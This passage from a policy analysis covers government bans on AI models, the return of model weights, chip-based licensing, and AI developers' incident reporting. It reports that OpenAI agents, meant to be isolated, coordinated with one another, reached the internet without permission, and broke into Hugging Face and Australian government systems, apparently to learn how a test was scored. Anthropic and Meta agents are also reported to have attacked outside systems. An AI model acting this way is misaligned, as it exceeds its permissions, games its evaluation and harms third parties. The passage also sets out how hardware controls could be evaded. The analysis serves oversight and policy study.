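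The ban seems to have done little harm at first to Washington's relations with its allies. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, even though the White House was still restricting their access to the models. This fits the earlier prediction that people who lose a model on a government's orders can rarely retaliate.

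The longer-term harm could be greater. The European Commission said the ban underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, announced plans for what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. If such projects succeed, even American developers that had nothing to do with the ban will lose customers. Full independence is doubtful, though, because most countries rely on American technology for some part of their AI systems.

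A developer can promise to resist a government order to cut off its customers, even though it can't promise that its government will never do so. RUSI cites Microsoft, which told Europeans in 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to cut them off. That promise would be worth more than an assurance of permanent access, because Microsoft could keep it.

### The suspended US–UK technology deal

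The United States has also suspended a non-binding agreement with Britain, the Technology Prosperity Deal. The memorandum, signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The AI part promoted exports and provided for joint research programmes and closer work between CAISI and the UK institute, including staff exchanges. It did not promise either government access to the other country's models.

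By mid-December the United States had paused the deal. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food import restrictions (Smout, 2025, *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*). British officials complained that Washington was seeking concessions on trade issues outside the technology partnership (Washington Examiner, 2025, *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the deal would resume once Britain made "substantial progress" in trade talks (TRT World, *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*).

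The memorandum's text supported Kratsios's position. The version published by the White House becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on a broader trade deal that the two countries had agreed in May 2025, and Britain signed it with that condition. But the memorandum doesn't define how much progress is enough, and Britain could point to some. By its own account, it had allowed in more American beef, and the two countries had agreed a framework on pharmaceuticals earlier in December.

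The memorandum also lets either government end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. The United States paused the deal instead, which stopped work on it immediately and let the US use the prospect of resuming it in negotiations.

On a literal reading, the United States therefore broke no promise, though Britain had good reason to feel let down. Washington paused the deal because it had become useful as leverage in a dispute about taxes, food and online speech. Nobody there seems to have found joint research or staff exchanges too burdensome. A government that relies on a non-binding technology agreement therefore has to consider all its other disputes with its partner as well as the burden of the agreement itself.

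The two governments tentatively restarted work on the deal in February 2026, beginning with civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts were stalled, according to a summary of the same Financial Times report by RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency. Kirkwood (2026) reported in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still only partial in late October. By then companies had abandoned some of the £31 billion in investment pledges announced alongside the deal. Britain had kept its digital services tax but said it was willing to discuss it.

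The two countries continued to cooperate where both saw a military benefit, despite the paused deal. In September 2026 their defence ministries announced a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

After the June ban, a paper from the University of Surrey advised countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would commit the US government, which a contract with Anthropic could not do. But a guarantee written like the Technology Prosperity Deal would be little safer than a contract, because the US government could suspend it over a tax.

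## Would a recipient hand back a model it had been given?

A country that fears losing a hosted model, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June 2026, has a reason to ask for the weights instead. A supplier that hands them over has to rely on the recipient's promise to return or delete them, and would probably never know for certain whether the recipient had kept that promise.

### What the recipient would have to give up

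To hand back a model, a recipient would have to hand back every copy of its weights, including backups, and each copy is small enough to carry. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single external hard drive.

The recipient may also have fine-tuned the model by training it further on its own data. The new weights would combine the supplier's work with the recipient's. A weapons laboratory could hardly return such a model, because the supplier might be able to extract classified information from it. The two sides would have to agree on deletion instead, which would leave the supplier with nothing to inspect.

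Distillation, in which the recipient collects the model's answers to many questions and trains a second model to imitate them, is a harder problem. The second model contains none of the original weights, so a promise to delete "all copies" would arguably not cover it. To cover it, the supplier would have to forbid training on the outputs or require the recipient to delete any model trained that way, and would need to see the recipient's training data to check.

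The recipient can't delete everything it gains from a model. Its staff will remember which tasks the model did well and how they got around its weaknesses, and they will have built software around it. Reuters reported in *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* that Maven, a military platform for intelligence analysis and targeting run by the data company Palantir, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code tool. A recipient would still have such prompts after handing back the model, and some would work with a rival's model.

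### Why nobody can prove they have no copy

It is much harder for a recipient to prove that it has no copy of a model than to prove that it has one. It can easily prove that it has one by running the model on questions the supplier chooses, or by computing a digital fingerprint of the file that matches the supplier's. To prove that it has no copy, it would have to open every computer and drive it owns to inspection, and convince the supplier that there were no others. Even then, an inspector might not recognise an encrypted copy, because it looks like random data.

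Random inspections work badly here because they are good at finding cheating on a large scale, and a recipient needs only one hidden copy to keep a model. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on using AI chips to enforce international agreements, includes a calculation that shows the problem. If inspectors examine one chip in every thousand and a cheat has tampered with *n* chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 1,000 chips but 0.1 percent for a single chip. Checking nine-tenths of a ministry's computers would give a 90 percent chance of finding a copy stored on one of them, but no chance of finding a copy on a drive in a safe.

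A hidden copy is only useful if someone runs it, however, and wide use is harder to hide. A ministry that secretly kept a model for thousands of officials would need a lot of computing power, and any of those officials might talk. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for such violations. A supplier can therefore be somewhat confident that a recipient has stopped using a model widely. It can be much less confident that a small team isn't using the model to find flaws in software, or that nobody has kept a copy for an emergency.

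### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, has had an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer since 2025. According to a Vox article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on the supercomputer, Venado, which had moved to a classified network. OpenAI confirms the deployment and says Los Alamos shares Venado with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

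The briefcases show how seriously both sides took the risk of theft when the weights were delivered. Recovering the weights would pose different problems, because researchers from three laboratories use the machine and OpenAI's engineers can't freely search a classified network for copies. People at Los Alamos also took to the model quickly, and one person told Vox of being surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it".

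Returning o3 today would prove little, because OpenAI has since released much better models. The real test would be a request to return a model that was still the best available, during a dispute that also made it uncertain whether the recipient would get a replacement.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon had such a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, although here the recipient wanted to get rid of the model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A safeguard recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see them. The company also told an appeals court that it had no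 "kill switch", according to Axios's *Anthropic* (2026). In these respects Claude Gov resembled a transferred model more than a hosted one. But it ran on partners' platforms, so the Pentagon may never have had a file of weights it could copy.

On 26 February, when talks over limits on military use were about to collapse, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier if it dropped Claude, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. The next day, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for "no more than six months", and that Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't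 help.

The deadline then moved twice. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. A 6 March memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo on 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. In July its research laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report them by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

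The contractors reported on themselves through an online form, and many could not easily tell whether they relied on Anthropic. A company may use software from a supplier whose own supplier relies on Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, partly because their software might contain Anthropic's open-source code. Turner expected many requests for waivers, which the Pentagon had said in March it might grant, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

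It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its final deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But several people familiar with the matter said that the department had been using Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

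These accounts of Maven are hard to reconcile. Michael had a reason to present the removal as nearly finished, while the BBC's sources included former officials and contractors whose information may have been out of date. If people this close to the Pentagon disagree about whether the Pentagon was still using a model, an outside supplier would be very unlikely to find out whether it still had a copy.

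The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude even though it wanted to and had alternatives. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems were "not just plug and play". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though Palantir would have little reason to admit problems to critics of a major customer. A recipient that liked its model and had no substitute would presumably take longer still, and could cite the difficulty of switching to justify the delay.

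Anthropic appears to have kept its own promise of a smooth transition, since one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff used Claude throughout the controversy. This wasn't much of a test, because the president had threatened the company with prosecution and it had no way to switch off the deployed models.

In both this case and Los Alamos, American companies supplied their own government under contracts, so they could sue. Anthropic did sue over its treatment, and in August it won the case in California. A foreign government that kept weights it had received under a non-binding memorandum would face no such lawsuit. The Pentagon was also removing Claude for its own reasons, and its contractors reported to the government rather than to Anthropic. The case is therefore good evidence about how hard removal is, but it can't show whether a recipient would give up a model it wanted to keep.

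### Why arms and nuclear material are easier to check

States that supply weapons or nuclear material face a similar problem. They often ask the recipient for an end-use assurance, which is a promise about how it will use the item, whether it may pass it on and whether it must return it. The supplier can check such a promise by counting. If it sends 100 missiles with serial numbers and inspectors later find 97, the recipient has to explain whether it fired, lost or sold the other three. Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material and compare the result with the records. But if they find the official copy of a model where it should be, they still don't know whether there are other copies.

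Returning model weights also means less than returning a physical object, because a government that gives back the drive may have kept a full copy. A navy that gives back a leased submarine keeps only what its engineers learned from it.

Promises about use are no easier to check. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, somewhat like an end-use assurance in a contract. But the court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025, when Claude was already in use on its networks, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all the limits as part of a new deployment, much as the obsolescing bargain would predict. Hegseth later threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. A supplier under the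 recipient's jurisdiction can therefore lose control of the terms even when it has a contract.

Nuclear controls may be a better model for chips than for weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity, and auditors would follow it from owner to owner. There are few suppliers to watch, since many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list.

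Counting chips would limit how widely a recipient could use a model it had secretly kept. But it would not reveal the copy, and a country with thousands of chips for legitimate work could run it on a few of them. To prevent that, the supplier would need some control over what the chips do.

### Can technology replace the promise?

The simplest solution is for the supplier to host the model and never hand over the weights. When the arrangement ends, the recipient has nothing to return except what it has learned or trained from the outputs. But the recipient then has to send its questions to someone else's servers, which may be unacceptable for weapons research, and it can lose access overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the University of Surrey paper that recommended guarantees of access between governments, also advises smaller countries to control inference,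 the stage at which a trained model answers requests. For a closed model, that means persuading the supplier to let it run on machines the country controls, which again raises the problem of getting the model back.

One compromise is an expiring licence. The recipient holds encrypted weights, which its chips can run only with a valid digital permit from the supplier. Each permit might last 90 days. When the arrangement ends, the supplier stops issuing permits. Any hidden copies then stop working when the last permit expires, so the supplier doesn't have to find them. This protection is weak on ordinary computers, because whoever controls the machine can alter the software that checks the permit or copy the weights from memory while the model is running. The check has to be built into hardware that the recipient can't open.

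Aarne and Petrie describe hardware of this kind, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it that could enforce rules on what the chip ran and give outsiders evidence of what it had done. A secure enclosure would surround both and disable the device if anyone tampered with it. They proposed this in April 2025. They doubt that existing commercial security designs would be strong enough for agreements between states, because chipmakers hurry products to market and buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are.

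The most serious weakness for handback is that one failure may be enough to defeat it. A cheat would have to compromise a great many chips to break a limit on training large models, but Aarne and Petrie note that it might need to compromise only one to extract a model. The recipient would then have an ordinary, unencrypted copy, and the permits would no longer matter. The enclosure is also the part that experts understand least. Engineers can check a chip's logic mathematically, but the design of physical defences is a much less established science.

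The recipient has reason to distrust hardware that lets the supplier end the arrangement, because the supplier could also use it to switch off the model during an unrelated quarrel. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a military customer might react. The government at first justified blacklisting Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but later dropped that claim. An appeals court still upheld the blacklisting in September, finding it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If that much influence counts as a security risk in a domestic supplier, few defence ministries will welcome a foreign supplier that can switch the model off.

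Aarne and Petrie suggest ways for rivals to share control. Each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a strong reason to make them hard to open. This wouldn't work for the processor that enforces the rules, because the side that built it could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. Instead, each device could have two of these processors, one from each side. Both would check every operation, and the device would lock if their results differed. This would protect the recipient against a hidden flaw, but not against a supplier that openly refuses to renew a permit.

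A longer permit would reduce that danger but would be worse for the supplier. The Pentagon gave itself seven months to replace Claude, so a recipient with a 90-day permit could be left without a working system if the supplier stopped renewing it. A one-year permit would allow time to switch, but the recipient could also keep using the model for up to a year after a falling-out. The two sides would have to agree on the permit's length before the transfer, when neither knows which of them will want to end the arrangement.

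### Sharing weights among allies

Belfield's paper also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together, in partnership with companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place at a few heavily secured facilities, and members would join partly for access to the chips. Members of such a partnership would need to agree on what happens to the model when one of them leaves.

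If every member had its own copy, a departing government could delete its weights in front of witnesses and the others still couldn't be sure it had no other copy. It might also refuse to delete them, arguing that because it had paid a tenth of the cost, it owned a tenth of the model. A country that had only borrowed a model would have no such claim. The risk also grows with the number of members. If each of six governments had a 5 percent chance of keeping a copy after it left or letting one leak, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 26 percent. Five percent may be too high for allies, who have more to lose from cheating than strangers do because they depend on one another for much else. But a single careless laboratory could leak the model even if the governments were on good terms.

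Keeping the weights at the joint facilities would avoid most of this. A member that left would lose its access, and nobody would have to search its computers. But the country housing the facilities could cut off the others, and after the June ban many allies would expect the United States to do so in a crisis. They could ask for a facility on their own soil, guarded by staff from several members. The host government could still seize it, but only openly, so the others would know at once that it had broken its promise, whereas they might not notice a hidden copy of the weights.

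Locked chips could eventually let each ally run the model at home, if their enclosures could withstand years of attack by a government. Until someone shows that they can, a supplier should send an ally only weights it could accept the ally keeping for good. Those might include the weights of a model a generation behind the best, which would still be useful for defending networks or analysing intelligence. Hosting the newest model is safer for the supplier than sending its weights, and the prospect of access to the next model gives the ally a reason to stay in the arrangement.

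## Do developers report incidents and help investigate them?

An organisation may never find out that a developer's model broke into its computers, because the developer has the best records of what happened. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into an Australian government health portal and the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence that its agents were responsible, but it took about a month to tell Australia.

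### What had companies promised to report?

Developers had made very few specific promises. In the 2023 White House pledges, companies agreed to share information about risks, and in the 2024 Seoul commitments, they agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Neither document defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and in neither did companies promise anything to the owner of a system that a model has broken into. The promises on public reporting mainly concern models that companies release, whereas OpenAI's break-ins in 2026 mostly involved internal models that it never meant to release.

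Australia had a closer arrangement with Anthropic, which agreed to share what it learned about emerging model capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute, under a memorandum that the Australian Government published on 1 April 2026. That would presumably include a discovery that Claude had hacked an Australian website. But OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of a breach by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

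Data-breach laws generally require an organisation to report the loss of personal data that it holds. They are a poor fit for a developer whose model takes somebody else's data. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) also reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent had not accessed personal information. OpenAI's conduct in both cases is therefore mostly evidence of what a developer does when neither a law nor a precise promise specifies what it must do.

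### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that developers share, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and, for Hugging Face's side, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
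|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to a hacking test, which they decided not to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing |
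| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI saw signs of trouble 55 days before it told Hugging Face that its agents might be responsible. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its own services. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, so what one team saw in May apparently never reached the people who could have acted on it.

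Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI came forward. It says the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, while OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July. Both dates can be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own role. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

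OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it recognised the attack as its agents' work, and told the public a day later. But by then Hugging Face's own investigation had already turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so Hugging Face or the FBI might well have traced the attack to OpenAI within days. In terms of the repeated-game model, the chance of discovery was high, so even a company that cared only about its own interests would probably have confessed.

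When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". It published an unflattering one 36 days later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) highlighted the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI kept its promise even though the report did some harm to its reputation, but the facts might have come out anyway. That same week, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

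OpenAI had also been quick to tell another affected company, JFrog, which makes the software behind the service that the agents had taken over. On 6 July, a day after its staff discovered the takeover, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have decades-old routines for reporting flaws to one another, but AI developers had no comparable routine for telling an unrelated party that one of their models had attacked it.

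### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. It reached an agreement with the evaluator METR on 29 July, eight days after its public disclosure. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was published on the same day as OpenAI's own report. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

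The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. This left out the signs from May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The questions also did not cover how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned repairs would work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, still depends on OpenAI's own statements and Reuters' anonymous sources.

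Within that scope, OpenAI became more helpful as METR pointed out gaps. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and finally gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. To check the larger set, METR picked 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

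The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data. They also couldn't question the model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said its own researchers were not allowed to use that model either. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, and they expect that some of the agents' mistakes remain in the report.

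OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that weren't disclosed in the text. METR wrote that OpenAI had made none.

Possible bias from money and goodwill is harder to deal with. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also admits knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

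According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Six days were enough to establish what the agents did, but not to find out why OpenAI missed it, even if the company had allowed that question.

### How Australia found out

Australia's case is a better test of willingness to report an incident, because the government had not noticed the break-in. The agent had been asked to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no medical records.

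After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs and found the breach. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. In early September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman may not have known about the breach by then, but OpenAI's security team had known for about three weeks. The government received formal notice only about a week after the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

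OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, at an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, and it offered a briefing. It said that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, so OpenAI did not hide the breach. But OpenAI chose the channel and some of the language of a researcher reporting a flaw, much as it had with JFrog, although this time its own model had exploited the flaw on a government's live system.

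Australian officials then added delays. Services Australia's security team first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a call with Altman. He said the delay in notifying the government and the way it was notified were both unacceptable.

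OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It said it should have told Australia in mid-August but had wanted to investigate and give a full account first (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). That is a plausible reason for a short delay, since a vague warning can send officials looking in the wrong place. But after a month of investigation, OpenAI's account was still inaccurate. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. According to IT-Online's summary of the apology, the model did retrieve credentials. Services Australia would have wanted to know that at once so that it could replace them.

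Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a second reason to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Asked why the company had not contacted ministers directly, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The choice of inbox supports this explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for why the email took four weeks.

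### Has OpenAI kept its new promises?

Before the breach, OpenAI had made no public promise to Australia about how soon it would report one. Kwon has since told the committee that OpenAI would notify those affected even if it did not fully understand what had happened, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that OpenAI would do so immediately and follow up with regular updates, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI also promised to help Australia work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

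Within hours of the apology, on 29 September, OpenAI learned that an agent had also entered a web application that holds data on fires for the National Parks and Wildlife Service in New South Wales. OpenAI told the authorities on 1 October, and the state government announced the breach the next day, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026).

| Break-in | Date | Days until OpenAI recognised it | Further days until it told the victim |
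|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 9 | 0 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 54 | 29 |
| New South Wales parks service | June | At least 91 | 2 |

The Medicare figures use the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* dates the discovery to 11 August, which would make the second delay 30 days.

Two days is a great improvement on 29, and Kwon cited it to the committee as a sign of progress. But OpenAI spent those two days on what it called an urgent technical and legal review, and notified the authorities only when that was complete. Under the rule that Kwon described the following week, it should have notified them before the review. OpenAI also had strong reasons to hurry in the parks case, because the apology had just been published and Kwon was about to appear before parliament. A breach discovered when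 OpenAI is under less scrutiny over Australia would be a harder test of the promise.

Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and KBC linked the two-day notice to this. Live monitoring can't have caught the parks breach, since that breach happened in June. In future cases it should shorten the first delay, which was the longer one for both Australian breaches.

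The promises leave OpenAI to decide what counts as a breach. According to MeriTalk, by late September it was notifying organisations when a model might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, or when a model's misbehaviour had harmed a website. OpenAI decided that its agents' dealings with a fourth Australian body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the data they obtained seemed to be public. The agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls. Cybernews cites a report by the broadcaster ABC that hundreds of agents tried different tactics for almost a week. Most organisations would probably want to know about such attempts, even failed ones.

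### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

Like OpenAI's models, those of Anthropic and Meta had attacked outsiders. In July Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, according to Smalley and Greig, while Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin.

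Both disclosures followed OpenAI's. The companies may have known earlier and waited until an admission was less embarrassing, or they may not have looked until the Hugging Face attack gave them a reason to. Anthropic's account supports the second explanation, at least in part. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that after the attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. If that is correct, Anthropic had nothing to report under its memorandum with Australia, but only Anthropic has seen the transcripts.

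Anthropic has not named the organisations its agents compromised. OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by 25 September, including governments and universities, and generally withholds their names when it needs to protect them. Victims may have good reason to want this, since an announcement can attract other attackers before the victims have fixed the flaw. But without names or dates, outsiders can't tell whether a developer informed its victims in two days or two months. This is the case for nearly all the organisations that OpenAI notified. The delay in the Medicare case is public because Albanese chose to speak and a senator later asked for the documents.

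### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Cooperation with investigators also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. METR's researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during their visits and found those conversations helpful.

On 9 October, three days after Kwon's appearance in Sydney, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

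The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An employee can be authorised to talk to an evaluator and still share information that the company's rules protect, such as details of an unreleased model. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages and the rules. OpenAI doesn't seem to have turned against METR, since it named METR as one of its embedded evaluators the following month.

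Even so, other employees may have become more careful. Suppose an engineer knows that a manager ignored an alert, and an evaluator asks a general question about monitoring. The engineer could mention the alert or answer only the question asked. If three colleagues have just lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with that evaluator, leaving out the alert looks safer, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators without asking permission.

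### Late detection or unwillingness to tell?

Most of the delay in these cases came before OpenAI knew what had happened. Australia was told of the Medicare breach 83 days after it occurred, and OpenAI had not discovered it for the first 54. Hugging Face waited nine days, all of them before OpenAI discovered what had happened. Even if OpenAI had told Australia as soon as it discovered the breach, the government would have learned of the security hole in its portal almost eight weeks late.

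But a developer is sometimes at fault for detecting an incident late. Chayes and Chayes excused developing countries for failing to report on ozone-damaging chemicals because those countries lacked the means to collect the figures. OpenAI did have the means to monitor its tests. It was already monitoring its models' reasoning when its own staff used them for coding, but had paid less attention to research tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Reuters' sources, staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many fast-moving tests, but a company with that problem can run fewer tests.

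OpenAI's conduct in the 29 days after discovery is better evidence of its willingness to report. It volunteered information about a breach that Australia had missed and might never have found, which counts strongly in its favour. A developer determined to hide its failures would have kept quiet, particularly if its executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing, as Reuters reported OpenAI's were. However, by late August the subpoena and the requests to preserve documents had made secrets harder to keep. OpenAI also said nothing publicly about Australia until the prime minister was about to speak or had already spoken. It seems to have been willing to tell the technicians who could fix the vulnerability, but slower to tell anyone who might make the breach a political problem.

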